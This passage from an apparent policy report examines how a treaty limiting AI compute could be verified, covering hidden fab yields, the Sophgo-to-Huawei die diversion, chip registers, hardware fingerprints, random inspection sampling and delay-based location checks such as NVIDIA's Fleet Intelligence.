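| Working dies | 441,000 | 409,500 |
| Rejected dies | 189,000 | 220,500 |
| Total | 630,000 | 630,000 |

The company has hidden 31,500 working dies among the rejects. Each could become an H100, and together they would be enough for nearly 2,000 clusters of the largest size the draft lets people keep undeclared. Ten thousand wafers is only about a fortieth of the number the four American designers used in 2025.

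An inspector could look for signs of the lie in the fab's other products. In a simple model where defects land at random, a yield of 70% on this die implies 0.044 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 65% implies 0.053. A 100 mm² phone die made on the same line would yield 95.7% at the lower defect density and 94.8% at the higher one. This difference would be measurable over thousands of wafers, but the company could easily attribute it to the design.

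Examining the scrap is much more effective. If the company has already removed the 31,500 good dies from its 220,500 declared rejects, the pile will be 31,500 dies short. If it has left them there to collect later, they make up one in seven of the pile, and testing 20 dies chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The company could fill the gap with real rejects from undeclared wafers, but the extra wafers should show up when inspectors compare the fab's log with the supplier's deliveries.

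Inspectors therefore have to count the scrap, test a sample of it and watch it being destroyed. For testing, they need the designer's own test programs, which designers will want to protect. They also have to define "working", because some rejects are only slightly faulty. NVIDIA sells H100s with 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks switched on, partly so that it can use dies with defects. A secret project would accept even worse dies. If one in six of the 189,000 true rejects could run at reduced speed, truthfully reported scrap would contain another 31,500 usable dies.

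Article V of the MIRI draft has a suitable rule. It treats broken and defective AI chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it prohibits salvaging parts without permission. The rule refers to chips, so the drafters would need to extend it explicitly to loose dies and rejected wafers.

### Cross-checks from memory and packaging

A hidden die is of little use until someone packages it with memory. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 31,500 H100s need 157,500 stacks. Buying these from one of the big memory makers would leave an unexplained surplus in its sales records. The cheater would have to falsify the records of two companies instead of one, probably in two countries.

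Stockpiles weaken this check. The seven million Samsung stacks in Epoch AI's estimate for December 2024 would be enough for 1.4 million chips with five stacks each. Memory makers also produce some defective stacks, and they could hide good stacks among the rejects, just as a fab could hide good dies. Inspectors would need to examine the scrap at the memory plants too.

Packaging yields are higher, but each chip falsely reported as a failure there is worth more, because it is finished, complete with memory, and needs only to be installed in a server. If a plant packages the 409,500 declared dies and overstates its failure rate by one percentage point, it hides about 4,100 such chips. A packaging plant should therefore keep its failed packages for inspection, even though they are a small fraction of its output.

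### What inspectors can check at the gate

The closest arms control precedent for monitoring a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. The treaty allowed inspections of former production sites for thirteen years. Inspectors could also continuously monitor a plant's perimeter and exits, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

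Inspectors at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk faced a version of the mixed-line problem. The plant still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, and inspectors had to tell the two apart without going inside. They did this from the gate, which was possible because a missile is several metres long.

Dies are too small for that approach. An H100's die is less than 3 cm across and about three-quarters of a millimetre thick. The 31,500 hidden dies would occupy 20 litres and weigh 46 kg, so they would fit in two suitcases with room for padding. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the fewer chips a forbidden project needs, the easier they are to take during transport. Gate checks might still deter individual employees from stealing, but they cannot replace counting and sealing dies inside the plant.

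The IAEA's methods are closer to what a fab would need. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. The agency also publishes guidance on designing facilities to make them easier to inspect. A chip inspectorate could publish similar guidance for the many fabs and packaging plants now under construction, for example by asking that all scrap pass through a single locked room.

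### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Probably the largest known diversion of AI dies involved chips ordered by one company and used by another, rather than false yields. The United States has restricted the supply of chips to Huawei since 2020. But in 2023 and 2024, TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products, according to an August letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). The dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The committee calls Sophgo a Huawei front company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

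TechInsights examined Huawei's processors in October 2024 and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC, whose own checks had missed this, then stopped supplying Sophgo.

Public estimates of the number of dies vary widely. CSIS gives more than two million "chips", while the House Select Committee on China's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025) gives nearly three million. The difference could be almost 30 times the number of dies hidden in the worked example. TSMC presumably knows the exact number of wafers, since it billed Sophgo for them. An inspectorate would therefore gain a lot from access to company records.

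A die count at TSMC alone would not have caught this, because TSMC made the wafers, recorded them and delivered them to the customer who ordered them. The false information was about who would use the dies and for what.

How much TSMC could have known is disputed. A foundry needs the complete layout of a die to print it, so TSMC's engineers could have looked for matrix units and estimated the TPP. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the restrictions, so it had an earlier design for comparison. Tweakers' Dutch summary of Reuters reporting cites an analyst who thought TSMC should not have accepted the order because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high.

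CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* is more sympathetic to the fabs, arguing that they had great difficulty detecting customers who misdescribed a chip's performance. One of its two authors, Fang-Wei Lin, used to be a lawyer at TSMC, so its view is informed but not neutral. In August 2026, the House committee still described a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC as a possibility.

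Inspectors would have had a better chance of detecting the diversion if they had followed the dies beyond TSMC. Article VI would have required Sophgo's dies to go to a monitored packaging plant and then to declared data centres, and inspectors there would have noticed if two million of them failed to arrive. Memory records could also have helped. According to the House Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights later found that critical components of Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as TSMC. An inspectorate with everyone's sales records might have noticed that Sophgo had no memory to go with its dies, while Huawei had memory but no declared source of dies. Huawei could have bought the memory through intermediaries too, but it would have needed a second cover story consistent with the first.

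### What the US foundry rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Previously, a foundry could largely rely on a customer's description of its chip. The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, which they need a licence to export anywhere.

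JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome this presumption. A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", can attest that the chip is below the performance threshold. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and certain other places, and verify the number of transistors. Or an approved packaging company can do both.

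Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. The transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a packager can estimate it from the die's area and the density of the manufacturing process, without trusting the designer. CSIS puts the threshold at around 30 to 40 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The threshold depends on the year of export and whether the chip contains HBM.

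The rule also requires foundries to vet chip designers and to report to BIS. It would have made Sophgo's scheme much harder, since companies with headquarters in China cannot become approved or authorised designers. But the rule also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. CSIS warns that a foundry may be unable to export even a slow chip if it cannot get a reliable attestation. A treaty inspectorate that used the same presumption would face the same complaints from makers of phones, cars and network equipment.

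For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule was fully in force. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement that had first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that BIS's guidance of May and June 2026 had failed to close a "foundry loophole". The House committee believed that TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, but feared that some might stop.

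BIS settled the question with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and imposes a new worldwide licence requirement on foundries and packagers when a restricted chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. It also leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Designers can no longer qualify as authorised if they come from a country, such as Israel, that is outside a list of US allies and Taiwan. They need BIS's approval instead.

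These controls still depend mainly on knowing the customer. An approved designer could order dies honestly and then divert some of them after delivery. To detect this, someone would have to count the dies again at the packaging plant and compare the result with the foundry's figure. The US rule lacks this check, which is part of Article VI.

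## Registering chips and inspecting them after sale

After a factory has counted a finished chip, a verifier must track it for as long as it remains useful. The usual proposal is a register that records each chip's identity, owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found such a register in seven. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would have chip makers report their output, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would check those reports against fab logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The reports would provide most of the information in a register, but sales records go out of date once buyers resell their chips.

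### One chip from the factory to the scrapyard

None of the proposals covers every step of a chip's life, so the table combines Article V of the MIRI draft agreement, Shavit's chip directory, and Baker's annex on chip accounts. Where all three leave a gap, the table lists the company that would have the missing information.

| Event | Who reports it | What would expose a false report |
|---|---|---|
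| Final test | Packaging company, which enters the chip's identifier | The count of dies, memory stacks and scrap |
| First sale | Designer and buyer, separately | A mismatch between their reports, or with customs papers |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Chips received compared with chips shipped and in stock |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Inspectors ask to see particular chips from the delivery |
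| Resale | Seller and buyer, before the move | The chip is not at the buyer's site |
| Repair | Operator and repair firm | The chip is neither in its rack nor in the workshop |
| Destruction | Inspector who watched it | A chip with the same identifier turns up in use |

The first sale can involve several companies. NVIDIA sells to some customers directly, while others buy from server makers such as Dell or from resellers supplied by distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors take a random sample of exported chips and follow each one through contracts, shipping papers, transport logs and the receiving site's intake records. It rejects tracing every chip this way because auditors would have to deal with many intermediaries in several jurisdictions. A treaty register would require less investigation, since each holder would report the chip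 as it changed hands, but the resellers would have to be in countries that could make them report.

Shavit makes the most recent holder of a chip responsible if it goes missing, which gives companies a reason to report honestly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same rule and argues that it would encourage every company in the supply chain to watch for diversion. The rule should work well against careless sales and ordinary theft, but it is weaker against a front company, which may have few assets to lose and whose owners may regard a penalty as a cost of getting the chips.

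### Article V and the alternatives

Under Article V, a state has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find its covered clusters (those above 16 H100-equivalents), move them into declared facilities and send a register to the technical body. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". The state must update it at least every 90 days.

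A state must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within the country or abroad, and the technical body must approve it. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips cross a border, both states must agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. Emergency transfers for safety or security can go ahead if the state gives notice as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks that they happened as reported. When a chip reaches the end of its life, its owner may destroy it only under supervision and by an approved method, and the state submits a destruction certificate.

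Scher and colleagues also considered staggered deadlines: 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on for smaller sites. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but they worry that it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips.

The 90-day updates are too infrequent to catch a violation on their own. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed could complete almost four training runs of 10^25 FLOP between updates. The transfer notices matter more, because the technical body can use them to keep its own copy of the register current. Baker foresaw that an operator who cannot produce a chip might claim to have just shipped it, and he suggests a minimum holding period at each site. The notices remove that excuse, because under Article V inspectors could ask to see the approved notice for the transfer.

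The same rule could make repairs slow. If 2% of the chips in a hall of 100,000 fail each year, about 38 fail each week, and sending one to an outside workshop would presumably count as a transfer. The draft treats broken chips as working ones and has no separate procedure for repairs. Operators would probably keep more spares on site, which inspectors would also have to watch. Watching spares is fairly easy, since a chip needs a rack, cooling and a network connection to run. Scher and Thiergart note that an owner can show that chips are idle by leaving them stacked on a table.

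By design, chips in groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents can stay off the register. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone buys or combines enough of these loose chips to form a covered cluster. Read literally, the 14-day notice applies to loose chips too. But Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they chose not to require formal registration of every chip and sale, because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters. The treaty text would have to specify whether the notice covers loose chips. As the draft stands, an inspector who finds eight H100s in an office has found nothing illegal and may have no register entry to check them against.

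Baker closes most of this gap by restricting where chips may be. His hypothetical treaty would allow AI chips of data-centre quality only in production plants, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, whatever the register shows. States would also declare the machines that make the chips. Baker wrote the annex to show that methods with a track record in arms control could verify such accounts, but he does not recommend it as policy.

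Shavit would have a group of governments run his directory. Each plant would hand wafers, dies and chips to the next under a documented chain of custody, and the directory would record the final owner's name with the chip's identifier. He would exempt individual buyers as long as they hold only a small fraction of the chips. The MIRI draft also tracks new chips from the factory, but for chips sold before the treaty, its Article V relies on each state to declare the clusters it already has.

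One country could also build a register by itself. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, a policy research group, examined a rule under which BIS, the US export control agency, would register high-end AI chips and require owners to report transfers. It found precedents in US rules that require companies to report transfers of military goods, but none for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies. The United States could try to compel those reports by threatening to cut the companies off from American supply chains, but Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. It also described BIS as severely underfunded.

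A treaty register has to include chips that are never sold. The group thought BIS could cover the market by working with two or three companies, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of sales. But those two made less than half of the AI chips produced in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a rule triggered by sales would have missed most of Google's and Amazon's chips.

### What an identifier proves

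Inspectors need to confirm that the chip they are examining is the one in the register. The simplest evidence is a serial number. According to Shavit, manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where people can read it both on the hardware and through software. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require unique identifiers. A matching number does not prove that the chip is the registered one, because a cheat could put the same number on another chip.

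A cryptographic key is harder to copy. The chip stores a secret number, and when an inspector sends it a random message, it uses the number to produce a reply that no other chip should be able to give. NVIDIA provides this as part of Confidential Compute, a set of features that protect customers' data. A correct reply proves that whoever answered has the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA did not design the system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope and put it in a decoy. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, which is a good reason to examine chips in person as well as remotely.

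The third kind of identifier is a fingerprint, a pattern of tiny differences that arise during manufacturing and that nobody chose or stored. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small variations in speed between the processing units of graphics chips to tell apart computers with identical hardware. Tee and Happel adapted the idea to AI chips. In their test, the chip's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A number called a seed determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The factory would record the results for many seeds before selling the chip. Inspectors would later choose one they had not used before, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

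The two researchers rented 24 NVIDIA H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the factory record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

That is impressive for software that needs no new hardware, but a treaty would need lower error rates. If the 98.8% held in real inspections, a check of 300 genuine chips would produce three or four false mismatches. Repeating the test should remove most of them. Nobody has shown that the fingerprints survive years of use, transport and temperature changes. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip, or to compute its fingerprint faster than expected.

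Registration would take about 23 minutes per chip. Monthly checks over five years would use 60 seeds, and each seed would need eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. Testing already limits the output of advanced chips, so manufacturers would notice the delay.

Two other papers support parts of the idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two cards of the same model. Their average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern of delays across the processing blocks differed enough for a classifier to tell the cards apart every time. Some of that pattern comes from which two of the die's 144 blocks are switched off on each card. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that such a pattern barely changed at full load, but it tested only two chips, which were different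 products.

Another method can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. Chips of different designs round numbers slightly differently, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the resulting errors as a signature. Two H100s would give the same signature, so the method could detect that an owner had replaced H100s with a different model, but not that the owner had moved the registered H100s elsewhere and borrowed others for the inspection.

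Keys and fingerprints can be checked only on a working chip. Inspectors would have to identify a dead chip by its physical markings, which are the easiest identifier to forge. An owner could put a working chip's serial number on a dud, have the dud certified as destroyed and secretly keep the working chip. The owner would need a supply of duds, which is another reason for inspectors to count the factory's scrap. Baker mentions storing old chips until they are obsolete or unusable as an alternative to supervised destruction.

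### How many chips to check

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which is too many to examine them all. Inspectors can instead choose chips at random from the register and ask to see them.

Suppose that a share *p* of the chips in the register is missing. A random check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that *n* independent checks all do so is (1 − *p*)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

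P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the probability that they detect no missing chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one. More generally, if a small fraction *p* of the chips is missing, inspectors need to check roughly 3/*p* chips for the same chance.

The number of checks needed to detect the loss of a given share of chips hardly depends on the size of the register. Three hundred checks are enough to detect a 1% loss from a hall of 100,000 chips or from the whole world's stock. But 1% of the world's stock is 200,000 chips, and losing far fewer would be dangerous. The table shows how many checks it takes to detect smaller losses from a register of 20 million chips.

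| Chips missing | Share of the register | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | about 600,000 |

Random sampling can find a large diversion with few inspections, but finding a small one takes many. A treaty concerned with clusters of a few dozen chips, such as the MIRI draft, therefore cannot rely on random checks across the whole register.

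The formula also assumes the register has no innocent mistakes. Suppose every chip holder is honest, but 0.2% of the entries are wrong because of late paperwork or typing errors. A sample of 300 would then have a 45% chance of including at least one apparent violation. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, and they might get used to accepting innocent explanations. Accurate repair and transfer records therefore matter even when nobody is cheating.

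What an inspection proves depends on how it is done. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want visitors could send the sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds sensitive data. This works well for his purpose, which is to read the activity logs on the chips. But an owner with several days to deliver a chip could fetch it from a secret data centre, so its arrival proves possession but gives little evidence of where it has been. To verify the location, inspectors would have to announce the serial numbers on arrival and see the chips in place. Baker adds that they should watch the exits of rooms and buildings, since staff could otherwise move chips around during the visit.

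### Inspectors, cost, seals and cameras

Shavit estimated the work needed for a more demanding task, finding a chip that was used in a forbidden training run. He assumed there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Completing that run in 30 days would take roughly 1,300 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching one of them within a month of the run ending, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

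The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, so the same calculation gives around 470 inspectors. The MIRI draft prohibits runs ten times smaller, which would raise the number to about 4,700. The draft avoids the need for so many inspectors by concentrating chips in a limited number of facilities under continuing inspection. If there are still too many sites to monitor, the technical body can order a state to consolidate its chips further. The draft also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

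Baker compared the burden of inspecting chips with that of nuclear inspections. He deliberately assumed a huge stock of 2.5 billion chips, and that a violator would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detecting the violation would then require 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. By his estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year when they check the inventories of nuclear plants. He calls all these figures extremely rough.

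Inspections would probably take up little computing time. Baker assumes that examining one chip stops 100 of them for a day, which seems reasonable now that many chips come in racks of 72. The 6,000 checks needed to detect 10,000 missing chips would then use 600,000 chip-days a year, or about 0.008% of the annual capacity of 20 million chips. Even 60,000 checks would use less than 0.1%. Staff, travel and the protection of trade secrets are likely to be bigger obstacles than lost computing time.

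*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for governments to deploy today, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras can cover the time between visits. A seal is a fastening that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace, so an inspector who finds it intact doesn't have to check every chip behind it. According to Baker, the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. If all 20 million AI chips sat in racks of 72, one seal per rack would require about 280,000. Technicians would also have to break a rack's seal to replace a part, so each repair would need a witness or a camera recording.

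Data centres already use security cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding tamper-evident ones, which inspectors would check on site, as the IAEA does. These checks would show whether anyone had removed or interfered with chips, without sending live pictures of a sensitive building abroad. For transport, Baker proposes putting cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles. Remote location checks could eventually mean fewer visits.

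### Chips that were never registered

Inspectors who sample chips from the register cannot find a chip that is missing from it. If someone turned the 31,500 hidden dies from the yield example into H100s, inspectors could find all 20 million registered chips where they should be and still not know about the unregistered ones.

Inspectors can partly compensate by working in the opposite direction, from the chip to the register. In what Baker calls "undeclared item inspections", they count the chips in a server room, compare the total with the declaration and look up the identifiers of a few. They also search areas that are supposed to contain no chips. Checking a building's design during construction, another IAEA practice, makes it harder to add a secret room. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists these design checks among its supplementary methods, which it describes as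 too narrow or too easy to evade to complete any part of verification alone. Design checks also help only at sites inspectors already know about.

The factory count gives inspectors an independent total to check the register against. For each model of chip, the number made should equal the number in the register, plus those in transit, those that owners may lawfully keep outside it and those with destruction certificates. Any chips not accounted for in this way are missing. Inspectors could do this sum with some confidence for chips made after factory inspections began. For the millions sold earlier, both the total and the first entry in the register would depend on company records and on what owners chose to declare.

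## Checking a chip's location remotely

Between visits, inspectors can check on a registered chip through location verification, which estimates where the chip is from how long it takes to reply to a message. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light.

### How a delay becomes a distance

The verifier needs a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. The server starts a clock and sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-written by a company that sells location checks, explains that the chip signs this number with a secret key. The server stops the clock when the signed reply arrives and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm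 signatures but not produce them. Because the number is new, the chip's owner cannot prepare a reply in advance.

The signal has to travel there and back, so the limit is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who thinks a state might build a special radio link should use the higher speed.

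| Round-trip time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at radio speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit at fibre speed. If signing and network delays took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, but the verifier can subtract those 4 only if it is sure they were spent that way.

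Other ways of locating a chip are more precise or simpler, but easier to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds delay-based checks the most promising, although satellite positioning is far more precise. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 NVIDIA B300s at addresses that appeared to be in China. It warned that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic relayed through China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A relay can change a chip's apparent address, but it also delays the chip's replies, so it can't make the chip look closer to a landmark server.

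### Telling countries apart, but not buildings

A single server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers about 3.1 million square kilometres. If a second server 1,500 km away measures the same delay, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, which is about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Sweden. More servers can narrow the area further, but a server close to the chip helps most.

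*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) says that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, 500 servers would be about 550 km apart, though a verifier would put most of them near data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the method, puts its accuracy at about 80 km (50 miles). That seems optimistic as a guarantee, because the whole exchange, including the signature, would have to finish in 0.8 milliseconds. The figure is more plausible as an estimate that subtracts the usual delays on nearby routes, but the verifier would then rely on those delays staying the same.

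How well the method separates two countries depends on the distance between them. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from Hainan to a server in Singapore would take about 20 milliseconds by fibre and at least 13 by radio, so a reply within 5 milliseconds comfortably rules out China. China is harder to rule out from Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A reply to a server there would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China if the signal travelled by fibre, or within 0.9 if it travelled by radio.

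US export controls usually depend on which country a chip is in. Under a treaty between the United States and China, knowing the country would not be enough, because both would lawfully keep AI chips at home. A cheating government would want to move chips from a declared site to a secret one, possibly in the same city. Moving a chip 10 km farther from the server adds 0.1 milliseconds to a signal's round trip, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Remote timing would therefore probably miss chips moved across Beijing, though it would detect a move from Beijing to Shanghai.

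Inspectors could get a tighter limit on a chip's location by putting a sealed landmark server inside each declared data centre. The signal would then travel only a few hundred metres, and most of the delay would come from the chip producing its signature. Inspectors could tell one building from the next only if that signing time were steady to within a few microseconds.

### What NVIDIA has built

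Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says two people told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration of location verification on H100s.

NVIDIA's version of remote location checking is part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that data-centre operators use to monitor their chips. TRT World reported that an NVIDIA official described the feature in December 2025, before its release, saying it would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimate their position from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Operators install a small program on the machines that contain the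 chips, and it sends readings such as temperature, power use and workload to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA has published the program's source code.

Fleet Intelligence can also check that a chip is genuine and running approved firmware. It uses NVIDIA's own certificates and remote checking service for this, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that this cryptographic check works only on the last two. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, so many older chips would be monitored without the strongest proof of identity.

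Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that NVIDIA first made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in the region. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a broader rule requiring some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have, and where, during US Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery.

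NVIDIA's announcement included neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties either. Each chip signs readings that include network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register. But it isn't clear how much weight an auditor would give network delay compared with the operator's own declaration.

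NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 20.2 million. By Epoch's figures, NVIDIA sold roughly 3.3 million chips in the first nine months of 2025, or about 100,000 every eight days. Even if every NVIDIA chip were enrolled, the service would not cover Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips.

### The Chip Security Act

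The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House version six days later. According to CSIS, the original bill would first have required exporters to add location verification within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have studied stronger features, such as tamper protection and ways to slow a chip down, which the government could have required within two years.

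Later versions are more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, lists three kinds of check and leaves room for others:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require one of these mechanisms for covered chips abroad, and only "to the maximum extent practicable". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this text and, while disclaiming legal expertise, makes the good point that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Timing checks avoid this problem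 because the server can send a challenge at any moment.

The location checks are meant to confirm which country a chip is in after it is sold and installed, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

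In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's House sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm it, so this is only Foster's recollection. Still, NVIDIA's product makes it hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible.

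Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that timing checks were the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

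The Chip Security Act had not become law by 3 December 2026. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) said the act was already part of the Senate's version, but two days later Newsroom America said it was being considered for inclusion. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass. This is a supporter's guess about a group of proposals, and the odds for the Chip Security Act alone could be lower.

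### Silent chips, optional software and stolen keys

A chip cannot answer a challenge if it is switched off or running without a connection to the outside world. A switched-off chip is harmless while it stays off, but a disconnected one might be training a forbidden model, and the verifier cannot distinguish the two by the missing reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that timing gives little information during shipping and storage, when diversion is a particular concern.

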